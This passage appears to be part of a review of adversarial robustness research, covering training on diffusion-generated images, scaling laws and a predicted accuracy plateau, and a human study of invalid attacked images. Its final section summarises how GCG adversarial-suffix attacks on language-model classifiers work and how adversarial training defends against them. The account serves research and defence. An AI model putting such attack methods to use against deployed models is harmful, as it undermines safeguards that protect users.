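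Lack of variety is a clearer problem for BigGAN, where 70% of the samples' neighbours were other BigGAN samples. A network trained only on BigGAN images had 43.3% robust accuracy on real test images and scored 51.6 points higher on new BigGAN images. A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.4% on real images, and the gap was 5.7 points. A million DDPM samples were better training data than the 50,000 real images their generator had learned from.

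The same measure helps explain why altering the existing images achieves less. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised robust accuracy to 57.5% when Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging. But 84% of the CutMix images they sampled had a training image as their nearest neighbour and only 4% had a test image, so they were mostly variations on the training images.

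Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, independently found that FID is a poor way to rank generators for robust training. For each of seven generators, they trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones. DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images and StyleGAN images gave 45.0%, although StyleGAN had the better FID. Another generator, with an FID of 4.61, gave 32.4%, which was lower than the 43.5% from a generator with a worse FID of 12.96.

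They proposed a different measure, called ARC. For each perturbation size ε, they trained a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. If A(ε) is the discriminator's accuracy, then

ARC = ∫ (A(ε) − 1/2) dε, for ε from 0 upward.

Without an attacker, even a four-layer network could separate real images from any generator's images almost perfectly, so its accuracy can't be used to rank the generators. Under attack, accuracy fell to the level of guessing much sooner for DDPM than for the others. ARC ranked all seven generators in the correct order.

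Sehwag and colleagues measured a classifier's robustness by the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. They proved that this average can differ between real and generated images by at most the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated images of each class would have to move to match the real ones. But ARC gives only a lower bound on that distance, so a low ARC doesn't guarantee that robustness will carry over to real images. The evidence for ARC is its success with seven generators on one dataset.

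### More images, larger networks and other datasets

With a million DDPM samples, the WRN-28-10 was more than two points behind the same network trained by Rebuffi and colleagues with 500,000 images from Tiny Images. Gowal and colleagues closed the gap by using a larger network and more samples. Their WRN-70-16 reached 63.6% with a million samples and 66.1% with 100 million, slightly above the 65.9% of the 2020 model that used Tiny Images. The run with 100 million samples was also much longer, so the 2.5-point gain can't be attributed to the number of images alone.

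Generated images also worked for guaranteed robustness. Using randomized smoothing and 10 million DDPM samples, Sehwag and colleagues correctly classified 66.2% of CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee against perturbations of up to 2/255. Carmon and colleagues had reached 63.8% with 500,000 real images.

Generated images helped less on ImageNet, which already has far more real images than CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding five million DDPM samples raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 by only 0.86 points, from 44.4% to 45.3%. A smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity.

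### A better diffusion model

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023; a different team from AdvXL's) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and kept almost the same training procedure. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% on clean images. The previous best robust accuracy was 66.1% without outside data and 66.6% with it.

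The paper's smaller experiments help separate the causes. In the first, the team varied only the number of generated images and trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs each time. An epoch here means 50,000 training images, however many are available. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the checkpoint that did best on a small validation set and for the final checkpoint.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
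|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robust overfitting lowered the network's robust accuracy by nine points; with 500,000 of them, it almost disappeared. In the earlier experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, DDPM samples also prevented it, but BigGAN and VDVAE samples did not.

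Most of the gain in accuracy also came from the first 500,000 images, partly because the training length was fixed. Generated images made up 70% of each batch, so the network processed only 14 million of them over 400 epochs. It trained on each image in the one-million set about 14 times, but could not use most of the 50-million set. Evidently, repeating images this often does little harm. The sets also differ in quality, because the team kept the highest-scoring million of five million images for the one-million set but did not filter the larger sets.

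Longer training made more difference. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's accuracy by 1.4 points. Generated images may therefore help largely by letting the network keep learning for longer.

To test how image quality affects robustness, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps used to produce each image. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.8%. Ten steps improved these to 2.5 and 62.8%, and twenty to 1.8 and 63.4%. Beyond twenty steps, both became slightly worse. Lower FID therefore goes with higher robust accuracy within a single generator, but accuracy improves little once the images are already good.

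Runs with a million images and a WRN-28-10 give an estimate of how much EDM itself contributed to the record. Unconditional EDM gave 62.5% and class-conditional EDM gave 63.4%, so class-conditioning added about 0.9 points. Unconditional DDPM had given 60.7% under somewhat different training settings, so the better images added at most about 1.7 points. Even this may be too high, because label smoothing, a change to the training targets, added 0.5 points in the team's own tests. Some of the same researchers had also reached 61.5% with DDPM images in 2022, using the same network, number of images and training length but a different loss.

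The rest of the improvement, from 63.4% to 70.7%, came from scale. Switching to the WRN-70-16 gave 65.5%. Training with five million images for 800 epochs raised this to 67.9%, and 50 million images, 2,000 epochs and a larger batch size raised it to 70.7%. Since additional images helped only slightly at a fixed training length, the longer training probably contributed most of the last five points. But scale alone doesn't explain the improvement over the earlier record of 66.1%, which was set with the same network, the same number of epochs and twice as many generated images. Better images and labels appear to matter more in long runs than in short ones.

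On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, a WRN-28-10 trained without generated images had 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%. When the generator was instead trained on the full ImageNet dataset, of which TinyImageNet is a subset, robust accuracy was 31.3%. The mixing factors differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a generator helps much more when it was trained on real images that the classifier was not trained on.

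### Vision transformers

WideResNets held the CIFAR-10 records until Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on the same 50 million EDM images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network and usually needs more data.

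After 2,000 epochs, a ViT-B/2, a medium-sized transformer, reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the WRN-70-16, which has three times as many parameters. Some of this small lead came from retuning the training settings for the transformer. The change of optimiser doesn't explain it, because it raised a WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000, passing the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved in 2024 with a larger WideResNet and better generated images.

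The transformer depended heavily on generated images. In shorter runs, tested against a 40-step PGD attack, a ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% with real images alone, 73.8% with 90% generated images, and 73.6% with no real images. Robust overfitting probably lowered the first figure somewhat, because Wu and colleagues tested the final checkpoint rather than the best one. Real images contributed almost nothing once generated ones were available. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that all the top models on RobustBench used generated data by December 2025.

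### Learning from the generator's internal representations

A diffusion model can also help a classifier without producing images. To remove noise, it has to compute internal features that describe what an image shows. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used these features as an additional training target.

During training, they gave the diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each clean image and recorded its internal features. The classifier received the attacked version of the same image. A small additional network translated the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and the loss rewarded similarity between the two:

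total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · similarity.

The diffusion model stays fixed, and the finished classifier doesn't need it. On CIFAR-10, the method added only about 4% to the training time. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
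|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.3% | 56.4% |

On CIFAR-10, alignment added 2.4 points without generated images and 0.5 to 0.8 points with them, so the benefits of the two methods partly overlap. The smaller gains still exceed the variation between repeated runs, and alignment used the same EDM model that had generated the images. Even 50 million samples therefore hadn't given the classifier everything useful that the model had learned. A generator can improve a classifier through alignment as well as sampling, although sampling gives the larger gain.

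Generated images also helped more on ImageNet than they had in 2021. Four million images from a newer diffusion model improved ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, by 4.9 points, while DDPM samples had improved a ResNet-152 by 0.86 points. ConvNeXt-B started from weights pretrained on other images, so the better generator may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

Alignment seems to require target features from a network that has learned to denoise images. When Huang and colleagues instead used features from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million generated images fell to 62.6%, below the result without alignment. With features from three other pretrained vision models, training on ImageNet collapsed within a few epochs.

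They also question whether generated images help mainly because of their quality, and suggest that it may matter more that diffusion samples are easier to classify than real photographs. But ease alone can't be enough, because BigGAN's samples were even easier to classify under attack and added only 1.6 points.

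## Scaling laws, the predicted plateau and the human study

More images, better images and larger networks all raise robust accuracy, but the experiments described so far don't show how to divide a limited amount of computation among them. Researchers study that question by fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used these formulas to train a model that set a record for robust accuracy and to estimate the highest robust accuracy that adversarial training can reach.

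### Fitting the loss

The team trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training images came from EDM and two related generators, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance. The team ran EDM with five numbers of denoising steps, which together with the other two generators made seven settings, with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. Four settings supplied up to 100 million images each, and the other three up to 30 million. Each network trained on almost every image only once, so a larger dataset also meant longer training.

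The loss is the TRADES loss on test images after a 40-step PGD attack. The main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second does the same for the limited number of images. E′ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images.

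The team defined data quality as 1/FID and let it change both B′ and E′:

B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^ε.

The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Worse images raise the irreducible loss because ε is positive. They also lower B′ because ζ is negative, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

To turn loss into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their trained models:

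robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

The record model, described below, had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65. The three terms of its predicted loss are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The last term, four fifths of the total, can only be reduced by improving the images. The predicted accuracy is 73.7%, and the model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The match is slightly less close than it looks, because the prediction is for accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

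The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It also predicted the losses for two generator settings left out of the fit, although it failed on the worst images, which had an FID of 35.5. The team also fitted a plain power law to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, and a more complicated formula in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images.

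### Dividing a fixed budget

A training setup is compute-optimal if it splits a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images in the way that gives the lowest loss. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For these networks,

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D.

The usual constant for language models is 6. Part of the difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image, so one pass through the network takes about 290 operations per parameter. The rest comes from the attack. For each image, ten PGD steps take about as much computation as 20 forward passes, the clean prediction adds one more, and the TRADES loss and weight update add six. The total is about 27 forward passes, compared with about three for ordinary training.

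The 70.69% model from Wang, Pang and colleagues had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters can process about 338 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained such a network, a WRN-82-8, and it reached 71.59%. It also needs less than a third as much compute to run as the larger model.

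This was a demanding test because the team had excluded runs with small networks and many good images from the fit. But the new network also used slightly better images and was deeper and narrower, so the 0.9-point gain may not come entirely from the new split.

With good images, the formula implies that network size and dataset size should each grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget. With the worst images, the power-law fit implies that much more of any increase in the budget should go to the network. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is often worthwhile for a model that many people will use.

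The team's best model, a WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The paper gives its training data both as 300 million unique images and as 500 million samples, because some images were used more than once. The team generated 100 million images with each of three generators, then went through two of the sets about one and a half times and the third about twice. One training image in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, so the actual number of passes was slightly lower. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, seven times as many as for the previous record, and raised robust accuracy by three points.

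### The plateau near 90%

If the network and the dataset grow without limit and the images are perfect, only the E term of the loss remains. That loss, 0.48, corresponds to 89.8% accuracy, so Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also put human accuracy at about 90% and estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

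Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit them. The largest run used to fit the main formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and 10³⁰ is four billion times as many. The line relating loss to accuracy also has to extend well beyond the losses of the models used to fit it, which were above 0.7 according to the same formula.

The three fits agree fairly well on the best split but much less on the limit. The table gives their losses for 10²⁵ operations with PFGM++ images (FID 1.76) and for unlimited resources with perfect images. The accuracies are calculated from these losses using the team's line.

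| Fit | 10²⁵ operations, FID 1.76 | Unlimited, FID 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | loss 0.50, accuracy 88% | no limit in the formula |
| Main formula | loss 0.61, accuracy 80% | loss 0.48, accuracy 89.8% |
| Formula with a quality bottleneck | loss 0.63, accuracy 79% | loss 0.52, accuracy 86.8% |

The power law has no irreducible term and therefore no plateau. In the other two formulas, that term could have come out as zero, so its positive value is some evidence that progress slows. But that evidence depends on how the curves bend over a fiftyfold range of network sizes and a twentyfold range of dataset sizes. With images as good as the team's best, the main formula levels off at about 84%, so the last six points depend entirely on better generators.

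It's also unclear how an FID of zero would affect training, because FID doesn't reliably rank generators by how useful their images are. Most of the variation in FID in these experiments came from running one generator for more or fewer steps, so they give limited evidence about the effect of perfect images.

The figure of 10³⁰ is even less certain than the plateau. With the published constants, that much computation gives 88.7%, and no amount gives the 90.46% that the team estimated for people. The curve is so flat at that scale that lowering the target by one point cuts the required computation by a factor of about 300. It is safer to conclude that scaling up this recipe to 90% is impractical than to rely on any particular estimate of the computation needed.

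Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion a few months earlier in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, with and without a million generated images, varying the network size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and training length. They fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation. Accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%.

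Their law describes computation spent mostly on things other than new images, since no model used more than the same million images. Accuracy grew faster with computation when models used those images, which fits the later finding that earlier models were too large for their datasets. A power law has no ceiling, so their result is evidence of slow progress but not of a plateau.

Their best model reached 60.14%. They couldn't reproduce the 63.6% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for a WRN-70-16 with a million generated images. Their own version reached only 59.9%, despite careful checks of the code and settings. This 3.7-point gap, caused by unidentified details, is larger than the 2024 record's gain over the 2023 record, which is a reason for caution about any curve fitted to one team's runs.

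### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the irreducible loss came from invalid adversarial images, meaning attacked images that no longer recognisably show their original class. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified both the attacked and the original versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4 classified only the attacked versions.

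The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

On average, the three people classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Adding the 7,371 images that the network got right gives 9,046 out of 10,000, hence the 90.46% estimate. GPT-4 classified 1,160 correctly, which gives 85.3% by the same method.

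This estimate assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 other images, which none of them saw. If they misclassified 2% of those, the estimate would fall by about 1.5 points.

A second problem makes the attack look more damaging than it was. The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images, about a quarter, before any attack, and many of these are probably hard for people too. The participants' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they classified about 89% of the originals correctly and misclassified nearly 300. They misclassified 954 of the attacked images, so errors they made without any attack account for about 31% of that total. The attack itself then lowered human accuracy on the full test set by about 6.6 points rather than 9.5. If the 25% is a relative drop, the share of errors made without any attack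 is about 42%.

The count of 727 has the same weakness, because the rule used only the answers for the attacked images. An image that nobody could read even before the attack would also count as invalid.

The web application showed each original image right after its attacked version. Participants may have classified the originals better because they were getting a second look, or worse because a wrong first guess misled them. The study had three participants, all from the team that had made the prediction, so it can show that invalid images exist but not precisely how many there are.

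### A limit of the benchmark or of the training

If an attack changes an image of a horse so that people see a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has arguably made no mistake, but AutoAttack counts the answer as a failure. This limit of the benchmark comes from assuming that a change of 8/255 never alters the class, so better training can't remove it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions the same assumption for CIFAR-100, but it does so to defend a disputed method and relies on example images rather than a study of human viewers.

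The irreducible loss in the scaling law is the loss that WideResNets trained with TRADES on generated images seem to approach as scale increases. Another architecture or training method could have a different limit, even on the same benchmark.

Both estimates are near 90%. This agreement is only weak support for Bartoldson and colleagues' explanation, although they treat it as evidence. The two formulas that have a limit put it between 86.8% and 89.8% with perfect images, and the human figure is too high in one respect and too low in another. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so 90.46% measures how often the original class stayed visible. An attack designed to fool people might lower it further.

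Invalid images also don't prove that a perfect score is impossible. A network could still give the original label to a horse altered to look like a dog, as long as no real image of a dog lies within 8/255 of the altered picture. An error is unavoidable only when the same altered picture lies within 8/255 of real images from two classes, and the human study didn't look for such cases.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. Without the 727 invalid images, their model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Comparing models fairly would require more than one list of invalid images, because AutoAttack alters the images differently for each network. Invalid images may also affect training. The team shows a horse that the ordinary 10-step training attack made look partly like a dog, though the network would still have been trained to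 label it a horse.

### The record since 2024

RobustBench still ranks the 73.71% model first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *MeanSparse* (2024) had appeared to improve on it without further training, by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack that works around the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original.

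The leaderboard is out of date, however. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in this category, none of them published after 2024. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which isn't listed, has the highest AutoAttack result reported since then, at 75.0%. Huang and colleagues reached 72.0% in 2026.

The transformer, with 302 million parameters, beat the WRN-94-16 by 1.3 points, although it trained on only 50 million unique images, which it saw several times each. The scaling law's constants were fitted to WideResNets and evidently don't apply to every architecture. But the transformer's score of 75% is too far below the predicted plateau to test that prediction.

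Nobody appears to have repeated the fits or the human study. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a formula relating attack success to model size, and it has no floor for attack success. But it describes models without adversarial training, so it doesn't test the predicted plateau either.

### Scale in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) is the closest comparison outside vision. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned pretrained language models into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam, and attacked them by adding a short string to the input. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly changes one token of that string, using the model's gradients to find the most damaging change. In each round of adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacked examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the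 pool and clean data.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because each round takes more computation in a larger model. Without adversarial training, increasing model size didn't reliably improve robustness.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For a model of fixed size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep the same success rate. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This is another extrapolation, based on models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

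These experiments largely avoid the problem of invalid inputs. Two of the tasks are built so that the added text can't change the correct answer, and the team checked a random sample from the others by hand. Enough rounds of training brought the attack's success rate below 5% for models of every size. The experiments covered only classifiers and a few kinds of attack, and the training didn't protect reliably when the attacker put the added text at the start of the input instead of the end.
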